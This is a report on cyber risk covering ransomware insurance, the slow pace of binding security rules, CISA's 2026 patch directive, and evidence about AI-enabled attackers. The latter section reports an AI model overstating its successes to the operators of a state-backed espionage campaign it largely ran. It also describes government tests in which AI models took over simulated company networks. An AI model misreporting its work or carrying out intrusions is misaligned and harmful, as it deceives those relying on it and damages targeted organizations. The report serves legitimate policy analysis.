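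Victims have become less willing to pay ransoms, which is indirect evidence that insurance is not the main thing sustaining ransomware. If it were, payments should have grown as more companies bought cover. Some security researchers argue that insurers encouraged the crime by paying for ransoms. In June 2021, the head of Colonial Pipeline told Congress that the company expected its insurance to cover the $4.4 million it had paid. But Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs, reported that the share of victims it worked with who paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that total payments fell by about 35% in 2024, to roughly $814 million. NAIC reports that the average ransom paid by Aon's American clients fell by 77% that year.

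Better backups, which insurers had been asking for, probably helped. So did police operations, including the seizure of servers belonging to the LockBit gang in February 2024. Victims may also have learned that paying doesn't guarantee that a gang will delete stolen files. These figures come from companies that sell services to victims and whose clients may be better prepared than most. Attacks haven't necessarily become rarer, since Verizon found ransomware in 44% of the breaches it analyzed for its 2025 report.

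### Insuring against attackers who use AI

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, and finance ministers and central bankers discussed it at meetings in Washington. Cyber insurance prices nevertheless kept falling in much of the world. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) contrasts the warnings of Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, with the fact that prices had not risen by October. *AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem* (Rosanes, 2026) points to the same tension, with premiums under pressure while a threat report from Anthropic described falling costs for attackers.

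Some insurers consider the alarm excessive. In *Mythos Myths*, Sclafane (2026) reports that Jim Williamson, the chief executive of Everest, said the media tended to exaggerate such stories and argued that defenders had the advantage. Dyson quotes Christopher Burgess, a cyber insurance director at Markel, who said that AI had so far mostly produced more convincing phishing emails and deepfakes. Of mass claims caused by AI agents that find and exploit flaws, he said, "We haven't necessarily seen it so much yet." But Tom Draper of Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, said that if attackers are scanning companies with better tools, insurers should do the same when they choose clients.

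In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad exclusion for claims arising from the use of AI, and from January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy language, offered insurers exclusions for generative AI. These exclusions are for liability policies and mainly concern what a client does with AI, such as publishing a chatbot's false statement, so they don't show that insurers expect more attacks by criminals who use AI. For cyber policies, Coalition instead added wording in 2024 that explicitly covers some attacks involving AI, including payment fraud with deepfakes.

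In a September study of insurers' filings with regulators, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND found that some insurers excluded AI losses but most took no position (reported in Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). Erin Kenneally thinks insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it (reported in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She has a commercial interest, because her company sells underwriters the evidence to price AI risks.

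Lawyers at DAC Beachcroft already use the phrase "silent AI" (Healy, McCoy and Hopkins (2026), in *Claude Mythos, silent AI and the insurance industry's next inflection point*). The comparison with silent cyber is justified. According to Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, four kinds of AI loss that AXA XL identified, including deepfake payment fraud and an outage at a major AI provider, could each fall under different policies. AXA XL did not say which policy would pay for which loss. If a large loss occurs before insurers settle the question, courts may have to, as they did for Merck.

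Low prices limit how large a rise in claims insurers can be expecting, though they don't prove that insurers dismiss the threat, because competition also keeps prices down. At a loss ratio of 53%, if expenses take another 30 cents of each premium dollar, claims could rise by about a third before insurers lost money. A tenfold rise would cost them $5.30 for every dollar of premium. Insurers are therefore betting that claims won't reflect anything close to Dimon's figure before they can raise prices at renewal.

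In 2019, insurers could reasonably expect to adjust to ordinary ransomware as they went, because claims arrived one company at a time. That expectation is riskier if AI lets attackers exploit the same flaw at thousands of companies in a few days, since an insurer would then owe a large part of its losses before most of its policies came up for renewal.

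## How long binding rules took to change

An insurer can revise its terms each time a policy comes up for renewal. A regulator usually has to draft a rule, hear objections, adopt the rule and then give companies time to comply. The regulator's steps have public dates, but the decision lag still depends heavily on which event is taken as the start.

| Event | Binding rule | Compliance date | Event to rule | Event to compliance |
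|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public description of Stuxnet, July 12, 2010 | US nuclear cybersecurity rule, March 27, 2009 | December 31, 2012, for the first safeguards | 15 months before the event | 30 months |
| Public description of Stuxnet, July 12, 2010 | Version 5 of the US electricity standards, November 22, 2013 | July 1, 2016, for the most important systems | 40 months | 72 months |
| Colonial Pipeline attack, May 7, 2021 | First pipeline directive, May 27, 2021 | May 28, 2021, for reporting attacks | 20 days | 21 days |
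| Colonial Pipeline attack, May 7, 2021 | Second pipeline directive, July 19, 2021 | Staggered, starting July 26, 2021 | 73 days | 80 days or more |

### Nuclear plants and the electricity grid

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has an official threat model called the design basis threat. It describes the attackers that a plant must be able to withstand, and since 2007 it has explicitly included cyberattack. The 2009 rule requires plants to protect the computers that handle safety, security and emergency response against attackers up to that level. The commission adopted the rule as part of a general revision of plant security after the September 11 attacks, not in response to Stuxnet. It therefore acted before the need arose, which Friedman doubted governments could do.

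Protections took years to put in place after the early decision. Each plant had to submit a plan and its own schedule for carrying it out by November 23, 2009. The first safeguards, including controls on portable devices such as USB sticks, were due at the end of 2012. Most plants finished the rest around the end of 2017, almost nine years after the rule.

The electricity industry drafts its own mandatory standards through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can order changes. The security standards, known as Critical Infrastructure Protection (NERC CIP), became mandatory in 2008. At first each utility decided which of its equipment was critical. Version 5 of the standards instead requires utilities to sort the computer systems that could affect the main grid into high, medium and low impact, with stricter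 safeguards for the higher categories.

Stuxnet probably contributed little to version 5. FERC had already ordered changes when it approved the first version in January 2008, and NERC started the project that led to version 5 the same year. The decision took 70 months counted from FERC's order, rather than 40 counted from Stuxnet. FERC approved version 4 in April 2012, only 21 months after Stuxnet became public, and utilities were due to comply in April 2014. But FERC let them go straight from version 3 to version 5, so version 4 never took effect. Its approval date is therefore a misleading measure of how quickly the industry responded to Stuxnet.

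Version 5 also did too little about the way Stuxnet reached Natanz. When FERC approved the version, it told NERC to add protections for USB sticks and temporarily connected laptops. Utilities had to apply these to their more important systems from April 2017, 81 months after Stuxnet became public and 51 months after nuclear plants had to control the same devices.

### Where the years go

*The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 people who had written, applied or audited NERC CIP. Most had worked for utilities, so their complaints tend to reflect the view of regulated organizations, and their time estimates are from memory. The interviews still explain much of the delay.

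Much of the drafting time goes into reaching agreement. A proposal passes through NERC's review, a drafting team, industry votes and further approvals by regulators, including some in Canada because the US and Canadian grids are connected. Seventeen of the interviewees commented on how slowly consensus forms. One said a standard could take two to four years to go live, and wondered whether it would still be relevant by then. The drafters are volunteers with other jobs, and a team of 20 can struggle to find a date when enough of them are free.

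Consultation also catches mistakes. One drafter gave the example of black start generators, small plants that can restart the grid after a blackout. If the cost of compliance forced them to close, a security rule would make the grid less reliable. But consultation also gives people who benefit from weak rules a chance to keep them weak. Another drafter had seen people from utilities with only low-impact systems join a team just to keep those systems out of the standard.

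Penalties also slow drafting. Utilities must meet every requirement without exception, and one interviewee said that even 99.9% effectiveness counts as a violation. Five of the 22 interviewees thought that lighter scrutiny and lower stakes in audits would speed up drafting. One described a lawyer arguing over a single word after technical staff had agreed on the text.

After approval, utilities have to find money and people, which 18 interviewees named as an obstacle. One said it takes a couple of years to get through the budget cycle and to buy and install new tools. Thirteen said generating equipment has to keep running, so crews can work on it only at planned times. Audits then take up the same staff's time. One company spent about 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, just collecting evidence.

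Faster drafting shortens only part of the time it takes to change a binding rule. In January 2023, FERC ordered a standard on monitoring traffic inside utility networks. It cited the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian spies hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. Eight interviewees said that NERC developed the standard, CIP-015, in about a year, compared with several years for a typical one. FERC approved it in June 2025, and the first utilities have until October 2028 to comply, almost eight years after SolarWinds was discovered in December 2020. Three-quarters of the operators surveyed after Stuxnet had also lacked network monitoring. One interviewee doubted that the people behind CIP-015 understood how much work it would cause.

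Detailed standards also become outdated while in force, a problem 16 interviewees raised. NERC CIP specifies the length and mix of characters in passwords, and an auditor complained that it therefore rules out the long, simple passphrases that specialists now prefer. Utilities must check for new security patches every 35 days, and then have another 35 days to install each one or write a plan to reduce the risk. A patch released the day after a check can therefore lawfully go uninstalled for about 70 days. One interviewee said the 35-day review was probably the "number one, waste of time," because many suppliers don't say which of their patches concern security.

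### The pipeline directives

Before May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees security for pipelines as well as airports, had only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines. It could act within weeks of the Colonial attack because Congress had already given it the power to issue emergency directives without the usual notice and comment. The first directive told operators of critical pipelines to report cyberattacks within 12 hours, name a coordinator who could be reached at any time, and compare their defenses with the guidelines within 30 days. The second, in July, required specific technical measures against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of network design.

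The 20 days in the table are counted from an attack that caused fuel shortages on the East Coast. CISA had already described, in February 2020, a ransomware attack that shut down a natural gas compression facility for about two days. The first directive came 15 months after that warning, and most of the delay was in recognizing that voluntary guidelines were no longer enough.

Operators and their trade groups complained that TSA had consulted them too little and that the second directive was too prescriptive. They said it applied measures suited to office computers to equipment that moves fuel, where a forced update or restart can interrupt service. A company that couldn't follow a measure had to ask TSA to approve an alternative. In October 2021 a group of Republican senators asked the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general to review how TSA had used its emergency power.

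TSA revised its rules within about a year. In May 2022 it doubled the time for reporting an attack to 24 hours. In July it replaced the second directive with one that set goals, such as separating office networks from control systems, and let each operator propose a plan for meeting them, subject to TSA's approval. Those plans were due in October 2022, almost 18 months after the attack. Even with the rewrite, pipelines moved about four times as fast as utilities had after Stuxnet. Because TSA had acted in haste, some operators spent the first year on measures that it then dropped or loosened.

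TSA's emergency directives expire unless the agency renews them, which it has done repeatedly. TSA proposed permanent rules in November 2024, 42 months after the Colonial Pipeline attack. The ordinary process was no quicker for pipelines than for electricity, where FERC approved version 5 of the standards 40 months after Stuxnet became public.

### CISA's patch deadlines

CISA can issue a binding operational directive without an industry vote, but its directives do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems.

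| Directive | Date | Flaws covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-01 | May 21, 2015 | Critical flaws on Internet-facing systems | 30 days |
| 19-02 | April 29, 2019 | Critical and high-severity flaws on Internet-facing systems | 15 days for critical, 30 for high |
| 22-01 | November 3, 2021 | Flaws known to be exploited, on any system | Two weeks, or six months for flaws numbered before 2021 |
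| 26-04 | June 10, 2026 | All flaws, ranked by risk | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next system upgrade |

The shortest standard deadline fell from 30 days to 3, and the rules also changed when the clock started and what made a flaw urgent. Under the 2015 directive, the clock started when the government sent an agency its weekly scan report. Under CISA's *BOD 19-02*, it started as soon as a scan found the flaw, even before anyone told the agency. Both directives ranked flaws by severity score, which estimates how much harm a flaw could do but not whether attackers use it.

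CISA (2021) replaced that assumption for the most urgent cases by creating the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws, and some of the most damaging attacks had combined flaws with medium or low severity scores. The directive also covered systems inside an agency's network, which the earlier directives had left to local policy. CISA grants no waivers, and an agency that can't fix a flaw in time must isolate the affected machine or remove it from the network.

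The two-week deadline was already too long in 2021 for about half of the flaws that attackers used, according to CISA's own figures. The agency said attackers used 42% of these flaws on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75% within 28 days. Like the IETF's assumption that the computers at each end of a connection are safe, the limit seems to have reflected what defenders could manage.

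CISA had also known since at least 2019 that attackers were speeding up, because its directive that year cited reports that the average time between discovery and exploitation was falling. If that trend is the capability jump, CISA took seven years from recognizing it to set a three-day deadline. If the jump is the arrival of AI models such as Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, the decision took about two months. CISA's stated reason in June 2026 only partly supports the second reading. *BOD 26-04* (2026) says that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack, which treats AI as speeding up an existing trend.

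### One flaw through the four tests

Directive 26-04 sets out four yes-or-no questions about each flaw on each machine. CISA publishes the answers to three of them, and each agency has to work out the fourth, exposure, itself. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a security research center at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the questions as follows.

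- Exposure: can untrusted people reach the machine over a public network such as the Internet?
- Known exploitation: is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Automation: can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to running the exploit?
- Technical impact: does the attacker gain total control of the software, or all the information on the system, as opposed to something more limited?

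The answers combine into 16 cases, which fit into a smaller table.

| Known to be exploited | Publicly exposed | Attacker's control | Deadline if attackers can't automate | Deadline if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial or total | Next upgrade | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
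| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

A case from October 2026 shows how the tests work. CISA gave agencies until Thursday, October 29, to fix flaws in PHP, software that runs many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). Attackers were already using the flaws, public websites are exposed by definition, and the impact is total because the flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*). With those three results, agencies must fix the flaws within three days and check for intruders, whether or not the attack can be automated.

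The deadline can change if the facts change, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Taking the server off the Internet would extend the agency's deadline from three days to 14, but only if attackers can't automate the attack. Otherwise the three-day limit stays, presumably because an intruder already inside the network could use the same exploit on many machines.

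If the agency had learned of the flaw before anyone used it, it would still have only three days if attackers could automate the attack, though it would not have to check for intruders. The largest change in the threat model is that Directive 26-04 can set its shortest deadline based on what attackers could do, whereas 22-01 set deadlines only after somebody had been attacked.

The directive also relaxes some deadlines. Directive 19-02 gave agencies 30 days to fix a high-severity flaw on a public website. The limit is now 60 days if nobody has exploited the flaw, attackers can't automate the exploit, and exploiting it gives only partial control. CISA examined one large agency and found that 1% of its flaws would fall under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

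### Phases of the 2026 directive

Agencies had to begin revising their patching policies immediately and update their procedures for ordinary flaws within 60 days, by August 9. The new deadlines become binding after 180 days, on December 7, 2026. CISA could already demand a fix within days before then, as it did in the PHP order almost six weeks earlier. Directive 22-01 had already let it shorten the standard limits in cases of grave risk.

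Cloud companies that host government systems face the same date. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, announced on June 16 that its new rules on vulnerabilities would become mandatory on December 7. It followed CISA by only six days because it already had the rules and just needed to set a date.

Some specialists doubt that agencies can meet the three-day limit. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA, expects such deadlines to be frequent and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic." CISA's accompanying guidance is stricter for flaws that require a check for intruders. It recommends collecting evidence and installing critical patches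 within 24 hours of the listing, and finishing a report on any intrusion within 72 hours.

### Did an executive order prompt the directive?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, eight days before CISA issued the directive. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told CISA to release binding operational directives within 30 days to speed up and prioritize the defense of civilian agencies' systems. CISA said its directive reflected the order's priorities. The claim is formally correct, because the President had ordered a directive of this type.

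CISA probably started the work before June 2. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said the agency had discussed the new time frames with several agencies in advance, and it had also analyzed one agency's flaws. CISA may have known what was coming, since the order's text was nearly identical to a draft leaked on May 22 (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). Even the leak came only 19 days before the directive. The order probably set the date of a decision that CISA was already preparing, so the eight days between the order and the directive don't measure how long the decision took.

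### What changes after the rule

A rule's date shows only when a regulator decided to require something, and organizations can miss the compliance date or meet it only on paper. Directive 22-01 required agencies to report on their patching but did not penalize missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA can scan Internet-facing systems itself, but it relies on agencies' own tools and reports for machines deeper in their networks. Verizon's patching figures mostly cover firms that the directive never bound, so they can't show whether agencies complied.

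Rules take effect later than the evidence behind them, and attackers may keep improving in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers need 40 days to exploit a new flaw and that this time halves every year. A regulator proposes a 20-day limit for fixing flaws. If drafting and compliance take three years, attackers will need only 5 days when the rule takes effect. If the whole process takes eight months, they will need about 25 days, and the limit will still be short enough. The slower regulator would have to propose a 5-day limit while the evidence still showed 40 days, and an industry vote would be unlikely to approve that.

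Directive 26-04 partly avoids this problem, because the answers to its questions can change without a new rule. If AI tools let attackers automate an attack that used to need a skilled person, CISA can change its answer on automation, which shortens the deadline in six of the eight combinations of the other three answers. But if automation became possible for most flaws, far more than 1% would fall under the three-day limit, and agencies would lose the time the directive is supposed to save them.

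Wiley Rein's lawyers point out that the guidance does not address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. An agency can still take an affected machine offline, but a patching deadline can't start until a patch exists.

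## Evidence on AI-enabled attackers and how far past cases resemble them

CISA's June 2026 directive gives agencies three days to fix some flaws that nobody has exploited yet, provided attackers could automate the attack. How much attackers can automate with AI therefore matters in practice, and there are two kinds of evidence about it. Researchers test AI models on computers set up for the purpose, which shows what a model can do under chosen conditions. Companies and agencies report on AI-enabled attackers, meaning people or groups that use AI models to find targets, write exploits or run parts of an attack. These reports cover real harm, but only from attacks that someone noticed and chose to disclose.

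### What the tests found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The company gave it only to selected technology and security firms because it feared what the model could do in the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). That May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's detailed results. In two of the three tests, the model had to turn a known, patched flaw into a working exploit. Attackers face the same task in the weeks after a patch comes out.

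| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Take full control through 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 21 flaws | No other model in the same setup; one managed 2 with private tools |
| ExploitGym | Run unauthorized code through 898 flaws in widely used software, with two hours for each | 157 flaws | 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model |
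| SCONE-bench | Find and exploit flaws in 12 programs that hold cryptocurrency, in simulation | $35 million taken | About $20 million for the next-best model |

Anthropic ran the trials of its own models and benefits from being seen as having the most capable one, but ExploitBench's creators, at Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd, verified its results on their test. The ExploitGym tests used software with some protections switched off, and Mythos Preview still failed on more than 80% of the flaws.

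*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office computers. A month later, a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

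The networks in AISI's tests of Mythos Preview had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, and could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

By December AISI had built a harder network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that it had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

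Zero Energy resolves only part of the earlier objection, because it followed many good security practices but had no security team watching and responding. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* adds that Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks, and that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial internal access than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can do with these models. Nobody has yet published a comparable test with active defenders.

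### What attackers have done

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes an operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organizations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also overstated its successes, so the operators had to check its results. Google has also reported a zero-day that attackers developed with AI, though one case shows only that this is possible, not that it is common.

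Most evidence of ordinary attackers using AI dates from the second half of 2026. ARTEX, a free program that uses AI to probe networks for weaknesses, came out in July. Its stated purpose was security testing, but attackers were misusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency named ARTEX as the tool getting the most attention and that it was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission.

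The NCSC also said that the attacks used no new weaknesses and gave typical attackers no ability they lacked before. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. The agency believed good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

That is probably accurate for most attacks, but the NCSC can describe only those it learns about. It noted that these tools are noisy and so easy to detect, and that later ones may not be. The agency would be less likely to see attacks by a patient group using a stronger model, so "nearly everything the NCSC has seen" may leave out the attacks that good practice is least able to stop.

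According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, a roughly eightfold rise in the daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the number of reports doesn't show how many. The reports could also come from a few campaigns that each hit many companies, which would be weaker evidence of a lasting change than 830 independent attacks.

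On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been under way worldwide since at least October, against several critical infrastructure sectors as well as government and law enforcement. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes a shift toward "largely automated" attacks. It calls AI "super intelligence" because of a presidential order. The FBI did not say how many incidents there had been or name any victims or culprits. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that CISA said earlier that week it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, as they did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

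More attempts raise the chance of harm even if attackers have learned nothing new. EPA's formula for water utilities already sets the yearly chance of a cyberattack at 1, so utilities can't enter a higher value when attempts become more frequent. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, one attempt a year gives a 5% chance of harm, but 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance. A utility that kept using 5% for the whole year would underestimate its chance of harm by a factor of about 13.

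### Jump or fast growth

AI ability appears to be growing fast by most measures. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Both estimates predate Mythos Preview. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that models already showed sophisticated cyber abilities throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 brought a notable improvement in February 2026.

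Cheng and colleagues nevertheless call Mythos Preview a "step-change". Both descriptions can be right because an attack succeeds only if every step does. In a hypothetical 32-step attack, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes about 3% of attempts, while one that succeeds 98% of the time completes about 52%. Steady progress on single steps produces a sudden rise in completed attacks. In AISI's April test, the average number of completed steps rose by about 40% from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but the number of completed attacks rose from none to three in ten.

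Whether a change in attacker capability counts as a jump also depends on whose threat model it is. AISI has tracked these abilities since 2023 and expected them to grow, though not this quickly. Its chief executive said it had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer." For a small firm that had relied on skilled attackers being scarce, the arrival of cheap automated tools in the summer of 2026 was clearly a jump.

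Two NCSC statements about the change seem to conflict, but one concerns past attacks and the other a test. In November the agency said that the tools in use gave attackers no new capability, referring to attacks that had happened, most of them with cheap or resold models. A week later, in December, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which concerned the best models in a test. Its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), adds that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want. An organization can thus keep many of its threat model's assumptions about motives and methods, but should revise those about the number, speed and cost of attacks. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

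The NCSC's statements show how hard it is to date the rise in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on September 22 that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts still had not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws companies were finding. Three weeks later, the agency dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The statements may refer to different things, since attackers using old weaknesses would not increase the exploitation of newly found ones. If they refer to the same thing, the agency took about two months to recognize a change it was looking for.

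### Healey's return to the worm years

Jason Healey, a scholar at Columbia University, thinks the near future will resemble the years around 2000, when worms such as Code Red took down large parts of the Internet every few months. In January 2003, Healey worked at an investment bank that cut itself off from the Internet for a week while it patched the flaw exploited by the SQL Slammer worm. The worm had scanned more than 90% of the Internet in under ten minutes.

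Healey distinguishes attacks that rely on deception, in which an intruder hides and studies a particular victim, from attacks that rely on widespread flaws. Worms needed almost no deception because nearly all computers had the same flaws. Deception became more important after Microsoft improved its software, security companies built layered defenses, and professional criminals and spies became more active. Healey argues that AI will now find tens of thousands of flaws, faster than organizations can patch them, and make crude mass attacks profitable again.

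This argument is supported partly by the claim that time to exploit has fallen from ten months to three hours. That figure largely reflects how the data were recorded, but the argument does not depend on it. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit Healey's description in one respect, because the tools are fast and noisy and do little to avoid detection.

A worm uses one flaw to enter every machine that has it, so a single patch stops it. The attacks the FBI describes instead combine several minor configuration errors and reuse login details found along the way, and these vary from one network to the next. Worm outbreaks eased partly because Microsoft could fix the flaws in its software for everyone, but no single company can correct the settings and retire the forgotten passwords of thousands of organizations.

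Healey also doubts that AI defenses will protect everyone soon. The best-funded security teams and the customers of large technology platforms would benefit first, while factory equipment, hospital devices and home routers would mostly lack that protection. Countries without leading AI companies would depend on American or Chinese ones, and the government has briefly shut off even American users' access to two Anthropic models. Healey does expect software to become safer eventually, once people have found and fixed most of the old flaws.

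Healey accepts that long, precise operations against determined defenders will stay difficult even with AI. He and Lindsay, the political scientist who played down Stuxnet, disagree about cheap attacks on everyone else. Lindsay's reassurance relied on sabotage being expensive, but taking over a simulated company network cost only $168, even if a real network with real defenders would cost more.

### Organizations that wait for damage

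In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) focus on what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor login. Many of these businesses have escaped serious attack. Murphy and Stone think this is mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and their time was worth more elsewhere, and partly because attackers feared arrest.

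If so, AI removes the protection without changing the organization. Attackers can hand work to a model, people with little training can attempt attacks, and investigators lose clues such as working hours and reused code. The paper predates the attacks of autumn 2026, which support its forecast that attacks would become more frequent. Its forecast that investigations would become harder remains unsettled. The NCSC found the new attacks easy to detect, but detection doesn't identify the attacker, and the FBI named nobody.

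Murphy and Stone expect such organizations to raise their spending only after substantial damage. Their main example is the credit bureau Equifax. In March 2017 it learned of a critical flaw and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old web application. Intruders entered through it in May, went unnoticed for 76 days and took data on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had found that Equifax lacked an accurate inventory of its systems. Equifax had therefore recognized the problem and decided to fix it but had not finished, so the example is better evidence of slow implementation than of ignorance.

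Such a company has reasons not to keep waiting. Gordon and colleagues showed that waiting can be rational, but their example assumes that the price of protection stays the same. Murphy and Stone point out that specialists are already scarce and that a wave of attacks would send many victims to hire them at once. In Gordon and colleagues' example, waiting a month would become the worse choice if the consultants' fee rose from $1 million to more than $1.32 million during that month. Modernizing old systems also takes months or years, and customers bear part of the harm until the work is done.

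The prediction may be too gloomy for some firms. In 2021 and 2022, insurers made multi-factor login a condition of cover, even for clients that had never been attacked. A business that moves its email or accounts to a large cloud provider also gets that provider's patching without having to improve its own. Murphy and Stone acknowledge this benefit of moving to the cloud, but note that many such companies still run software of their own.

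### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Some researchers think it is too early to know whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Murphy and Stone describe a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in which more investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. A fixed system has a limited number of flaws, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If each side independently finds the same share of the flaws, the number the attacker can use rises at first as that share grows, then falls as the defender finds most of them.

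| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 5 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | About 1 |

AI tools that raise the share of flaws each side finds from 5% to 50% make the system less safe, while tools that raise both shares to 99% make it safer than it was at the start. This assumes that the defender improves as much as the attacker. If the attacker finds 90% and the defender stays at 5%, the attacker can use about 86 flaws. New features can also add flaws, so the defender may never reach the rates at the bottom of the table.

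David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more for now because automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. Martin reports that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital that lets a tool change its network without supervision might disrupt its own clinics, while an attacker loses little if a tool breaks something. This short-term view is compatible with the bottom row of the table.

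### Four points of comparison

The earlier cases are useful as guides only where they resemble the present one, and they do so unevenly.

| | Stuxnet | Leak of NSA tools | Ransomware | AI-enabled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior warning | Little in public | A patch 59 days before WannaCry | Years of smaller attacks | Published tests and official alerts |
| Defenders' access to the same tools | Only after discovery | Only after the leak | Of little use to defenders | Selected firms from April 2026, more later |
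| Flaws involved | Several, aimed at one plant | Mainly one | Many | Many |
| Pattern over time | One event | One release | Gradual growth | Repeated advances |

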